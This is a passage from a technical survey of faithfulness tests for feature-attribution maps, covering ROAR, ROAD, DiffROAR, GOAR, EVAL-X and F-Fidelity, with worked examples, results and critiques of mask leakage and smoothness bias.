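$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\,\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = \begin{cases}1 & z > 0\\ 0 & z \le 0.\end{cases}$$

The vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ are fixed, and $\eta$ and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ are fresh noise. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so four features contain information about $z$ and the other twelve contain only noise. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model by least squares and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve noise features.

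Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the deletion test made the worst ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features had been removed, when the informative ones start to be removed too. "A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" concludes that ROAR detected the bad ranking and the deletion test did not.

There is another way to read this result. The noise $\eta$ is shared between the features, so a model can use a feature that contains only noise to clean up one that contains signal. With $x_1 = z/10 + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, the second feature on its own reveals nothing about the label, but $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z/10$ exactly. The same thing happens with 16 features. If the noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is independent across features, the best linear model gives feature $i$ a weight proportional to

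$$a_i - d_i\,\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert^2 + 0.01},$$

which is generally not zero even where $a_i = 0$. The original model really did depend on the "uninformative" features, and the deletion test was right to register that. A retrained model can do without them because the four informative features are enough to cancel the noise among themselves. So ROAR correctly found which features the task requires, but these weren't the only ones that the model was using.

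### Is the retrained model the right one to test?

The best-known objection to ROAR also rests on the difference between the task and the model. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, wrote in a published review that people use attribution maps to learn how the model they have makes its decisions. ROAR trains many new models, so it does not test whether a map is faithful to the original model.

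Hooker and colleagues accept that the models differ and respond by considering two cases. If accuracy drops more than it does with random masking, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model as well. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the original model did not use those pixels, and the low score is justified, or other pixels contain the same information.

The first half of this reply is reasonable when the original network is accurate and networks of the same design tend to learn similar things. But it's an inference about what a typical network would use, and Song and colleagues give a small counterexample. The features are two independent coin flips, and the label equals the first. One explanation marks whichever flip the model relies on, while another always marks the first, whatever the model does. When half the features are masked, following the second explanation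 always removes all information about the label, so it gets the best possible ROAR score even though it contains no information about the model.

Several papers that use ROAR describe it in terms that concede the objection. *GANMEX* (2020) treats it as more of an indicator of the key features in the dataset. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019) says it examines whether the highlighted features are important over the whole dataset for a model to learn. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) says ROAR concerns the variables that matter to a model's accuracy, which need not be the ones that matter to any specific prediction. On this reading, ROAR is decent evidence about attribution methods in general but poor evidence about a particular network that behaves unusually, even though unusual behavior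 is a common reason for wanting an explanation.

The same NeurIPS reviewer gave an example. Suppose that images of handwritten digits also have a mark in the corner that reveals the label, and that a network uses only the corner. A faithful map highlights the corner. ROAR then masks it, the new network learns to classify the digit from its shape instead, and accuracy stays high. A map that wrongly highlighted the digit as well would get a better score.

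### Redundant pixels

The corner mark and the digit are redundant because either is enough to identify the class. Photographs also contain a lot of redundancy, judging by the 63.53% figure, so this problem could affect almost any ROAR result.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until the last redundant copy is masked. They therefore mask at many levels and look for a sudden drop, like the one in the 16-feature test. This works if the map ranks all the copies highly, so that they are masked before the irrelevant pixels. It fails for the network that looks only at the corner, because a faithful map gives the digit no special rank, so the drop could come at any level.

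The ROAR paper describes a version of this failure. It recommends recomputing the importance scores after each round of retraining for models that ignore some of their inputs, such as a decision stump (a rule that looks at very few features). It treats this as unnecessary for deep networks because they allow every pixel to contribute, but a network that can use every pixel may still rely on only a few.

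Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, applied the advice to deep networks that classify text. Take the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Masking "great" hardly affects performance, because a retrained network can judge the review by "liked". Their Recursive ROAR recomputes the scores with the retrained network, so "liked" now scores as important and is masked too. On the 16-feature data, using a linear model's weights as the explanation, the recursive version matched the ideal removal order, while ordinary ROAR fell short of it. On medical records about diabetes, only the recursive version showed that gradients did better than random.

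Madsen and colleagues therefore argue that ordinary ROAR can either show that an explanation is faithful to some degree or leave its faithfulness unknown. By that standard, the poor scores of gradients and Integrated Gradients on ImageNet don't show that those maps were wrong. But after the first round, the recursive version takes its importance scores from a retrained network, which moves the test even further from the model that the user wanted to understand.

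### DiffROAR: the top pixels against the bottom ones

A map could also beat or lose to random masking without showing whether its high-ranked pixels are more useful than its low-ranked ones. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compare the two directly. For an attribution method $A$ and a fraction $k$ of the pixels, they define

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(A, k) = \mathrm{PredPower}(A_k^{\text{top}}) - \mathrm{PredPower}(A_k^{\text{bot}}),$$

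where PredPower is the best accuracy that a network of the given design can reach when it trains and runs on images showing only those pixels. In practice they estimate it by retraining, and average the difference over five runs. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the low-ranked pixels are the more useful ones. The same subtraction on the ImageNet table above, with $k$ at 10%, gives 0.9 points for the gradient and 52 for SmoothGrad-Squared.

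Shah and colleagues tested gradients on four image collections, ranking pixels by the size of the gradient and ignoring its sign. Among ordinarily trained networks, small ones scored above zero on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, but no better than random on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet had negative scores whenever they saw less than 40% of the pixels, which means the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest.

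Cai and colleagues' explanation does not fit this result well. Ranking scores by absolute value should remove the sign problem, but gradients ranked this way still did worse than random here. The sign of the scores probably explains some of the poor results in this literature but not others.

Gradients from adversarially trained networks, by contrast, scored above zero on all four datasets, and the scores rose as the training attacks got stronger. On SVHN with 10% of the pixels visible, they scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than gradients from ordinary networks.

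DiffROAR still relies on new networks, and Shah and colleagues call the lack of a known right answer a key shortcoming of ROAR, so they built BlockMNIST, a dataset that has one. Each image stacks two blocks in random order: a handwritten 0 or 1 that determines the class, and a fixed pattern unrelated to the class. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy on it, and blanking the fixed pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

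Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient was marking places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. When they put the digit at the top of every image, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted the digit and not the pattern. For a simplified version of the data, they prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer can have equally large gradients at every position where the signal might appear. Such a gradient may accurately show where a change could affect the output, but it's a poor guide to which part of a particular image the network used.

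## ROAD: what the shape of the mask gives away

Retraining lets a network get used to masked images, but it also lets the network learn from the masks. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good map marks the object, so ROAR masks the left side of some images and the right side of others. The object is gone, but a new network can still get every answer right by checking which side is masked. Because accuracy doesn't fall, ROAR gives the good map a terrible score.

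Mask leakage is information about the class that a classifier can read from the shape of the masked area alone. It makes good maps look bad when the test masks the top-ranked pixels, and can also make bad maps look good when the test keeps those pixels. Rong and colleagues imagine a map that leads the test to mask images of one class from the top down and images of the other from the bottom up. The map explains nothing, but it gets the best possible LeRF score because a retrained network can separate the classes perfectly by the position of the masked area.

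Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, had already found an extreme case in L2X, an explanation method that trains one network to pick the important pixels in an image together with another that predicts the class from those pixels. On handwritten digits, L2X reached 96% accuracy with a single pixel per image. One pixel can't show whether a digit is a 3 or an 8, so the first network must have recognised the digit and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. Jethani and colleagues warn that a network retrained for ROAR could learn the same code. Puli et al. (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, later proved that ROAR does not rank explanations without such a code above those that contain one.

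Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients aren't trained to pass information to a second network, so their masks might leak much less. Rong and colleagues measured how much these masks leak.

### Separating the pixels from the mask

The ROAD paper describes leakage in terms of mutual information. $I(A;B)$ is the average number of bits that knowing $A$ reveals about $B$. With two equally common classes, the best possible classifier is right 50% of the time if images carry 0 bits about the class, between 75% and about 89% of the time if they carry half a bit, and always if they carry 1 bit. Mutual information can therefore serve as a proxy for the accuracy that ROAR measures.

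Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask, and $x'$ the image after masking and filling. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side is the evaluation outcome, everything the filled image reveals about the class. The first term on the right is the feature information, which is what the image reveals to someone who already knows the mask. The test should measure this part. The second term is the mask information, which is what the mask reveals by itself. Rong and colleagues call the last term the mitigator. It is what the mask would still add for someone who has already seen the filled image, and it cancels some or all of the mask information.

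In the left-or-right example, suppose the map masks exactly the half that contains the object, and the other half is plain background. Once the mask is known, the background reveals nothing more about the side, so the feature information is 0 bits. The mask itself reveals the side, which is 1 bit. If the fill is black, the mask is visible in the image, so knowing the mask adds nothing to what the image already shows, and the mitigator is 0. The outcome is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and a retrained network is always right.

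Suppose the fill blends in so well that nobody can find the hole. The mask would still add its full bit, so the mitigator is 1 and the outcome is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The network can do no better than chance, which is the right result for a map that found the object. Rong and colleagues accept that no fill can hide the mask completely in general, because an image and a mask that both depend on the class must share some information. A fill can only make the mask as hard to recover as possible.

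### A network that saw only the masks

Rong and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10: Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop, and three averaged versions of each (SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad). They trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, as black-and-white images with no pixel values from the photographs. On masks from Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, it classified almost 80% of the test images correctly. The original network reached about 85% on the full photographs, and guessing would give 10%.

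They also trained a small network to tell original pixels from filled ones in masked images. With the mean colour as fill, the network made almost no mistakes, so the mask information was large and the mitigator that should cancel it was close to zero.

The masks may be so informative partly because they trace the object's outline. Another likely reason is that the original network computed each map from the whole photograph, so the mask can reveal that network's prediction. The 80% figure doesn't prove that networks retrained for ROAR relied on the masks to that extent, since they could also use the remaining pixels. But in the ROAR results for the same attribution method, accuracy was 74.9% with a tenth of the pixels masked and 75.0% with half of them masked, as one would expect if the network were inferring the class from the mask.

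### Noisy linear imputation

To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues estimate each missing pixel from its surroundings. Adjacent pixels in photographs are usually similar (on CIFAR-10, direct neighbours have a correlation of 0.89 and diagonal neighbours 0.82), so a weighted average is often a good estimate. The procedure, which they call noisy linear imputation, works as follows:

1. Treat the value of every masked pixel as an unknown.
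2. Write one equation for each masked pixel, which sets it equal to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal neighbours get 1/12 each, so the weights add up to 1.
3. Insert the known values of the unmasked neighbours. If a neighbour is also masked, it stays in the equation as an unknown.
4. Solve all the equations together. Each one involves only a few pixels, so this is fast even when many pixels are missing.
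5. Add a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a network can't learn to recognise the filled pixels as exact averages.

For example, suppose an image gets steadily brighter from left to right, with columns of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mask hides two adjacent pixels in one row, $a$ in the second column and $b$ in the third. The equations come to

$$a = 0.3 + \tfrac{b}{6}, \qquad b = 0.533 + \tfrac{a}{6},$$

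and their solution is $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.6$, the values that the mask had hidden. The method can't recover a dog's eye from the middle of a large hole, though. It fills the hole with a smooth blend of the colours around it.

The small network was much worse at picking out pixels filled in this way. A generative network hid the mask even better, but it added false details, such as new patterns on a dog's body, and produced artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing. It also needed its own training and tuning, so Rong and colleagues recommend the simpler fill.

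### Agreement between the two orders

Rong and colleagues combined this fill with the original classifier, without retraining, and called the result Remove and Debias (ROAD). Their main evidence for ROAD is that the rankings of attribution methods are more similar between MoRF and LeRF. With a constant fill and retraining, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad was the worst of the four Integrated Gradients variants in MoRF order and the best in LeRF order. With the new fill, it was the best in both orders, and the ranking of the other three variants was also the same in both.

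The table gives the rank correlation between the MoRF and LeRF rankings of all eight methods, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Food-101 is a collection of food photographs that Hooker and colleagues also used.

| Fill | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-10, not retrained | Food-101, retrained | Food-101, not retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.26 | 0.32 |
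| Noisy linear | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| Generative network | 0.32 | −0.07 | 0.32 | −0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, noisy linear imputation raised agreement between the rankings from none to moderate, with or without retraining. Rong and colleagues suggest that mask leakage may have caused much of the earlier conflict, but two other results make this less certain. The generative fill hid the mask best but produced less agreement on CIFAR-10 than the linear fill did, so something other than leakage must also affect the rankings. On Food-101, ROAD (the linear fill without retraining) gave two unrelated rankings, while a constant fill gave weak agreement. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves were often very close on Food-101, so tiny differences could change the order.

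Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, also found that a realistic fill does not guarantee consistent rankings. They filled the removed regions with content generated by a diffusion model. Integrated Gradients ranked worst of three attribution methods when they removed the most influential regions first, and best when they removed the least influential first. They propose scoring a map by the gap between its curves for the two removal orders, which gave consistent rankings across 40 ways of removing regions.

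It isn't obvious that the two orders should agree completely. As Rong and colleagues note, one attribution method may be particularly good at identifying irrelevant pixels. Also, one order tests necessity and the other tests sufficiency.

### The saving in computation

ROAR took 3,903 seconds to evaluate one attribution method on CIFAR-10, and ROAD took 33.3 seconds on the same machine, about 99% less. Nearly all of the difference comes from skipping the retraining. A constant fill without retraining took 18 seconds, and retraining with the linear fill took longer than ROAR.

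The new fill makes it easier to defend skipping retraining. With a constant fill, the rankings with and without retraining were barely correlated (0.15 in MoRF order and 0.09 in LeRF order). With the linear fill, the correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.94. On Food-101 they were 0.81 in both orders, so this result holds up much better than the agreement between MoRF and LeRF.

ROAD takes less computation than ROAR, but it also ranks explanation methods somewhat differently. In MoRF order, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.66 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on Food-101. If Rong and colleagues are right about leakage, the rankings should differ, because ROAR's partly reflects how much the masks leak.

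Skipping the retraining also changes the purpose of the fill. Although the original classifier might mistake the shape of a hole for a familiar object, like the oval that looks like a balloon, it has never trained on masked images, so it can't have learned that a hole on the left means "left". The fill in ROAD therefore probably serves mainly to reduce distribution shift. Rong and colleagues attribute the agreement between retrained and original networks to a smaller shift.

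Constant fills are still common. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports ROAD scores on ImageNet as a check against leakage, but it uses what it calls a fixed imputer. If that means a constant fill, the check omits the part of ROAD that hides the mask.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found that an extreme fill can almost erase the differences between maps' scores. They ran a deletion test on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. With a fill darker than anything in the scans, the best attribution method scored 0.346, barely better than the 0.355 for random order. When they instead made the transformer ignore the masked patches, which requires no fill, the best score was 0.336, against 0.512 for random order. This approach depends on how a transformer processes patches, and an ordinary convolutional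 network such as ResNet has no equivalent.

### Blurry maps score better

ROAD makes the removed pixels harder to detect, but the attribution map still determines the shape of the removed region. Song and colleagues argue that this leaves a more basic problem in both ROAR and ROAD, in a critique of ROAR first posted in 2023 and revised in 2026.

They start from the data processing inequality, a theorem which says that processing data can't add information that wasn't there before. Suppose someone blurs an attribution map without looking at the model. Let $X$ be the image, $A$ the original map, $\tilde{A}$ the blurred map, and $Z$ the model together with the attribution method. Then

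$$I(Z;\tilde{A}\mid X) \le I(Z;A\mid X),$$

so for a given image, the blurred map reveals at most as much about the model as the original did. If blurring still improves the ROAR score, a better score can't by itself be evidence of more information about the model.

Their example with two coin flips, where the label equals the first flip, shows that such an improvement is possible. The map gives the flips scores of (2, 1) if the model relies on the first flip and (1, 2) if it relies on the second. ROAR masks the flip with the higher score. For the first model, this hides the label, so a retrained network can only guess and gets 50% accuracy. For the second, the label stays visible and a retrained network gets 100%. The average is 75%.

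Suppose we replace both scores with their sum and subtract a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ from the second. The map becomes $(3, 3-\varepsilon)$ for both models, so it loses its one bit of information about which model it is supposed to explain. Yet its score improves, because ROAR now always masks the first flip and accuracy is always 50%.

This example is contrived, because a model that relies on the second flip would be useless as a classifier, and the processing step happens to put the one useful feature at the top. It shows that ROAR can fail this way, but not that it often does.

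Song and colleagues then looked for the same effect in photographs. They began with two controls that contain no information about any model. One masks random pixels, and the other masks a single random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the accuracy of retrained networks on CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. Lower accuracy means a better ROAR score.

| Share of pixels masked | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
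|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
| 30% | 72.69 | 43.84 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 70% | 67.72 | 17.05 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

With half the image masked, the random rectangle scores 43 points better than random pixels, probably because masking scattered pixels leaves traces of every part of the bird, while a rectangle can cover the head or the whole body. An attribution method that marks compact regions can therefore easily beat the usual random-pixel control, even if those regions are arbitrary.

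Next, Song and colleagues applied two filters to real attribution maps. A Gaussian filter blurred each map slightly, and a max-pooling filter replaced each score with the highest score in the 3 × 3 square around it. They compared nine maps on three image collections at three masking levels, giving 81 comparisons for each filter and test. The Gaussian filter improved the ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Max-pooling improved the ROAR score in 74 and the ROAD score in 76.

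These counts don't reflect the size of the improvements, some of which were small. The effect was strongest on CUB-200. Grad-CAM was an exception. It showed no clear pattern on any of the three collections, because its maps are so coarse that filtering changes them little.

It makes sense that ROAD doesn't solve this problem. Its fill can restore an isolated pixel almost exactly from its neighbours, so masking scattered pixels removes very little information. The fill can't restore the inside of a large block. ROAD could even favour compact masks more than ROAR does, although the difference between 78 and 76 is much too small to show this.

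Even without filtering, the smoothness of the maps largely predicted the results. Song and colleagues measured smoothness by total variation, which adds up the differences in score between adjacent pixels and is low for a blurry map. In a simple linear fit across attribution methods, total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the masking level.

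Blurring may sometimes make a map better. If a gradient map consists of a smooth signal plus random speckle, the blurred version may rank the pixels more accurately even though it contains less information, just as removing the speckle from a noisy photograph can make it much easier to read. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, so the 76 and 78 improvements may be a mixture of real gains and bias. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of bias, because they had no signal for blurring to bring out.

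Song and colleagues advise against ranking attribution methods by ROAR or ROAD scores alone, though they don't recommend abandoning either test. They suggest reporting total variation alongside the scores so that readers can see whether a method ranked higher merely because its maps were smoother. A random-rectangle control would be easy to add. On CUB-200 with half the pixels masked, a method that brought accuracy down to 40% would look excellent compared with masking random pixels (71%) but poor compared with masking a random rectangle (28%).

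### GOAR: moving the image

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* tries to repair the test by avoiding masks. It treats an attribution map as a direction and moves the image a certain distance in the opposite direction, so every pixel changes in proportion to its score.

Subtracting a map leaves a faint pattern in the image, and a retrained network could learn to predict the class from that pattern, much as it could from the shape of a mask. GOAR therefore adds a little noise and uses a diffusion model to turn the result back into a plausible image. It then retrains the classifier and counts the misclassified test images. Moving an image too far can make the classes distinguishable again, so an image misclassified at one distance still counts as an error at greater distances.

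The paper's simplest experiment uses 64 features that average +1 in one class and −1 in the other. Any one of them identifies the class fairly well, so masking has little effect until nearly all are gone. The experiment starts with the correct attribution and adds increasing amounts of noise. ROAR and ROAD give the same results however noisy the attribution is, while GOAR scores the accurate versions higher.

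The paper also tested GOAR on tabular data, where a simple model such as logistic regression provides a known correct attribution. Across three datasets and six measures of agreement with that attribution, GOAR's scores correlated positively with agreement in all 18 cases, while ROAR's correlated negatively in all 18.

GOAR depends heavily on the diffusion model. Without it, every attribution method scored worse than random on the image datasets, as they often did under ROAR and ROAD. Cleaning up all of CIFAR-10 took three to four minutes on one graphics card, not counting retraining. The test may also favour gradients by design, since moving an image against the gradient of a class score is the most direct way to lower that score. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did score best. According to the paper, erasing pixels is still acceptable if the aim is to rank individual pixels by importance,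 which is how most people use an attribution map.

Cai and colleagues object to both ROAD and GOAR because neither method ties the fill value to the baseline that many attribution methods use. With a black baseline, for example, Integrated Gradients may give a high score to a white pixel in a field of snow. ROAD fills that pixel from the snow around it, which changes almost nothing, so the high score looks like a mistake. A black fill would match the baseline but make the mask visible again.

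## Models trained in advance to accept masked images

Another compromise is to keep a simple fill and train a single classifier on randomly masked images, whereas ROAD keeps the original classifier and changes the fill. Researchers then use this one network to score the maps of every attribution method. Masked regions disturb it less than the original classifier because it was trained on images that contain them.

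Random masks also prevent the network from learning from mask leakage. In the example of the object on the left or right, random holes are equally common on both sides for every class, so a hole's position is unrelated to the class. When the researcher later tests a good map, its mask will still cover the object's side, but the network will not have learned to infer the class from that.

### EVAL-X and its limits

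Jethani and colleagues used this idea in EVAL-X, their test for explanation methods that encode the answer in their choice of pixels. They train an evaluator network from scratch, hiding each pixel with probability one half, independently of the image. In theory, the best possible evaluator returns the true probability of each class given the visible pixels.

L2X's single-pixel explanations of handwritten digits gave 96.0% accuracy with the network trained alongside it, but only 11.4% with EVAL-X, which is close to guessing. Accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3% for INVASE, a second method of this type, but only from 93.8% to 86.7% for Jethani and colleagues' own method, which learns to select pixels using a predictor trained on random masks.

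They also checked whether one evaluator can replace many. They used artificial data with 11 features, which form 2,048 possible subsets, and trained a separate model for each subset. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than these models but preserved the general pattern among the explanation methods.

That check is harder to extend to images. A digit image has 784 pixels, and hiding each with probability one half nearly always leaves between 350 and 430 visible, so the evaluator has almost certainly never trained on an image with one visible pixel. The 11.4% is believable because one pixel gives little information about a digit, but a low score for a very small set of pixels could also come from distribution shift.

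### Counterfactual training for text

EVAL-X also has no direct connection to the model that a user wants to understand. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, objected that its scores may not show whether an explanation is faithful to that model. They proposed training that model to accept texts with missing words. For each text in a training batch, their counterfactual training adds a copy with the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words, chosen at random.

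They motivate this with a classifier that has learned to label single words as positive or negative. To test an explanation, a researcher replaces the word with a blank token. The classifier never saw that token while training for this task, so its answer depends largely on chance factors such as its random starting weights, and the explanation's score depends on them too.

Counterfactual training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. It also changed which explanations scored best. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues measured how much confidence a model lost when given only the words an explanation marked, so lower scores are better. LIME hides random parts of an input and fits a linear model to the effects, while Anchors searches for words that keep the prediction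 fixed. Anchors scored better than LIME on ordinary models (11.9 against 20.0) but worse on counterfactually trained ones (31.0 against 27.1). Hase and colleagues computed new explanations for each model, so the reversal may come partly from the explanations and partly from the test.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

How much an image classifier needs training on masked images depends on its design. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and found that ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards unrelated classes such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". They call this missingness bias. When a quarter of the image was blacked out, most of ResNet's changed predictions had little to do with the original ones. A small vision transformer did much better when they left the missing patches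 out of its input. Even with black patches, the transformer was less affected than ResNet.

The bias made a deletion test on ResNet almost useless. Jain and colleagues removed the regions that LIME ranked highest and counted how many predictions changed. They compared maps from the ResNet being tested, a copy trained with another random seed, and the transformer, along with a random ranking. All four changed ResNet's predictions at about the same rate. When they tested the transformer, its own maps changed the most predictions, followed by maps from a copy trained with another seed. The ResNet and random maps had little effect.

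Jain and colleagues then retrained both networks with a random half of the patches missing. On ResNet, the deletion test now distinguished between the maps and ranked ResNet's own first. The transformer's results changed little, so Jain and colleagues conclude that researchers can test a transformer directly, without retraining it.

### How F-Fidelity keeps masks small

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) combines random-mask training with a limit on how much the test removes. It copies the classifier and fine-tunes the copy on images with up to a share $\beta$ of their pixels set to zero, where $\beta$ is normally 10%. It then uses this same copy to score every attribution method.

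Suppose an image has $n$ pixels and a map marks the top $s$. A deletion test would remove all $s$, which could be most of the image. F-Fidelity removes a random sample of

$$k^+ = \min(\alpha s,\ \beta n)$$

marked pixels, where $\alpha$ is normally one half. It repeats the draw 50 times and averages the results. If $f_r$ is the fine-tuned copy, $y$ the correct class and $x^+$ the image after the removal, the score over the test images is

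$$\mathrm{FFid}^+ = P\big(f_r(x) = y\big) - P\big(f_r(x^+) = y\big).$$

A good map should have a high $\mathrm{FFid}^+$, because removing the pixels it marks lowers accuracy. A matching score, $\mathrm{FFid}^-$, is computed by removing at most $\beta n$ of the unmarked pixels, and should be low.

For example, a 32 × 32 image has 1,024 pixels. If the map marks the top 10%, or 102 pixels, the test removes 51 of them at a time. If it marks the top half, half of those would be 256 pixels, which is over the limit, so the test removes 102.

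The limit keeps the number of missing pixels within the range seen in fine-tuning but doesn't control their arrangement. Fine-tuning spreads the missing pixels over the whole image. If a map marks a compact region, the test can remove half the pixels there and none elsewhere, a pattern that was rare or absent in the copy's fine-tuning.

The limit also weakens the test of sufficiency. LeRF eventually leaves only the marked pixels, whereas $\mathrm{FFid}^-$ always leaves at least 90% of the image. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a fine-tuned ResNet lost only 0.13 points of accuracy when a random 10% of the pixels were missing, so even a poor map could get a good $\mathrm{FFid}^-$.

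With the limit, the scores can help estimate how many pixels matter. Once the limit applies, the test removes the same number of pixels however many the map marks. If the map marks irrelevant pixels as well as the important ones, the random sample includes more irrelevant pixels and $\mathrm{FFid}^+$ falls. Zheng and colleagues prove that, for an ideal ranking and under simplifying assumptions, the score rises until the marked set covers the most important group, and falls once the set is larger than both that group and $\beta n/\alpha$ pixels. On coloured digits that filled 10 to 25% of the image, the measured curves bent roughly where predicted, though more smoothly.

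### Ranking maps with known amounts of noise

To check the scores, Zheng and colleagues needed maps whose order of quality they knew. They mixed random noise into a map from an established method at six levels, from none to 100%. A good test should rank the cleanest version first and pure noise last.

The table gives the rank correlation between the known order and the order each test produces when it removes marked pixels, using the area under the curve over all map sizes. The signs are reversed from the paper's, so 1 means the correct order and −1 means the exact reverse. "Plain deletion" removes all marked pixels and uses the original network. R-Fidelity, an earlier test by several of the same researchers, removes a random sample of the marked pixels, without fine-tuning. The classifier is always a ResNet. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and LayerCAM is a method related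 to Grad-CAM.

| Images and starting map | Plain deletion | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

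F-Fidelity is never worse than the others, and on CIFAR-100 it is the only one that puts Grad-CAM and LayerCAM even roughly in the right order. But R-Fidelity ties with it in the other three rows and on vision transformers for both collections. Much of the improvement seems to come from removing a random sample of the marked pixels, while the fine-tuning and the limit seem to help in the harder cases. When the tests removed unmarked pixels instead, all four produced the correct order in every row.

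The negative values mean that a test gave noisier maps better scores. In plain deletion, this is probably because noise breaks up Grad-CAM's compact regions into scattered pixels, and scattered holes greatly disrupt an ordinary ResNet. Zeroing a random 10% of the pixels cut its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73.2% to 41.8%. For ROAR, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the cause is mask leakage or trouble in retraining. Leakage would fit, since noise also destroys whatever the mask's shape reveals about the class.

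This experiment is fairly easy to pass. It shows whether a test can detect random noise in a single map, but users usually want to compare different attribution methods, whose errors may not look like noise. For example, the experiment doesn't include a map that consistently highlights the wrong object. The comparison also leaves out ROAD.

F-Fidelity is much faster than ROAR. Evaluating two attribution methods on Tiny-ImageNet took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR. Fine-tuning took up most of F-Fidelity's time but is done only once, so each additional method would add about 550 seconds, compared with roughly 3,700 for ROAR.

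### Training for more consistent rankings

A different complaint about masking scores is that the best attribution method changes from one image to the next. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, tried to reduce this by changing how the classifier trains. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha_K = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

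where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings for different images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

One of their changes adds masked or blurred copies of the images to training. Another replaces the usual loss, $-\log p$, with the focal loss,

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. With $\gamma = 2$, an image that the network already classifies with $p = 0.9$ counts only a hundredth as much as usual, while one with $p = 0.5$ counts a quarter as much. This discourages overconfidence, and Gomez and Mouchère hoped that confidence would then fall more steadily as the test masks more of the image.

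They trained ResNet-50 on five image collections and compared 12 attribution methods using eight masking scores. Training with masked copies and focal loss raised alpha by 0.067 on average. Adding adversarial perturbations as well raised it by 0.083, although adversarial perturbations alone lowered it slightly. The effects varied widely. On photographs of cars, masked copies and focal loss raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.36 for a score that hides the marked regions, but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.50 for the average drop score.

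Gomez and Mouchère used bird photographs and the deletion score to compare four methods that disturb the image. RISE came first for about 60% of the images on the ordinary network and for more than 80% on the network trained with masked copies and focal loss. With this training, the share of images needed to identify the same winner as the full set fell from 47% to 29% for Grad-CAM and its relatives, but rose from 70% to 76% for the four methods above.

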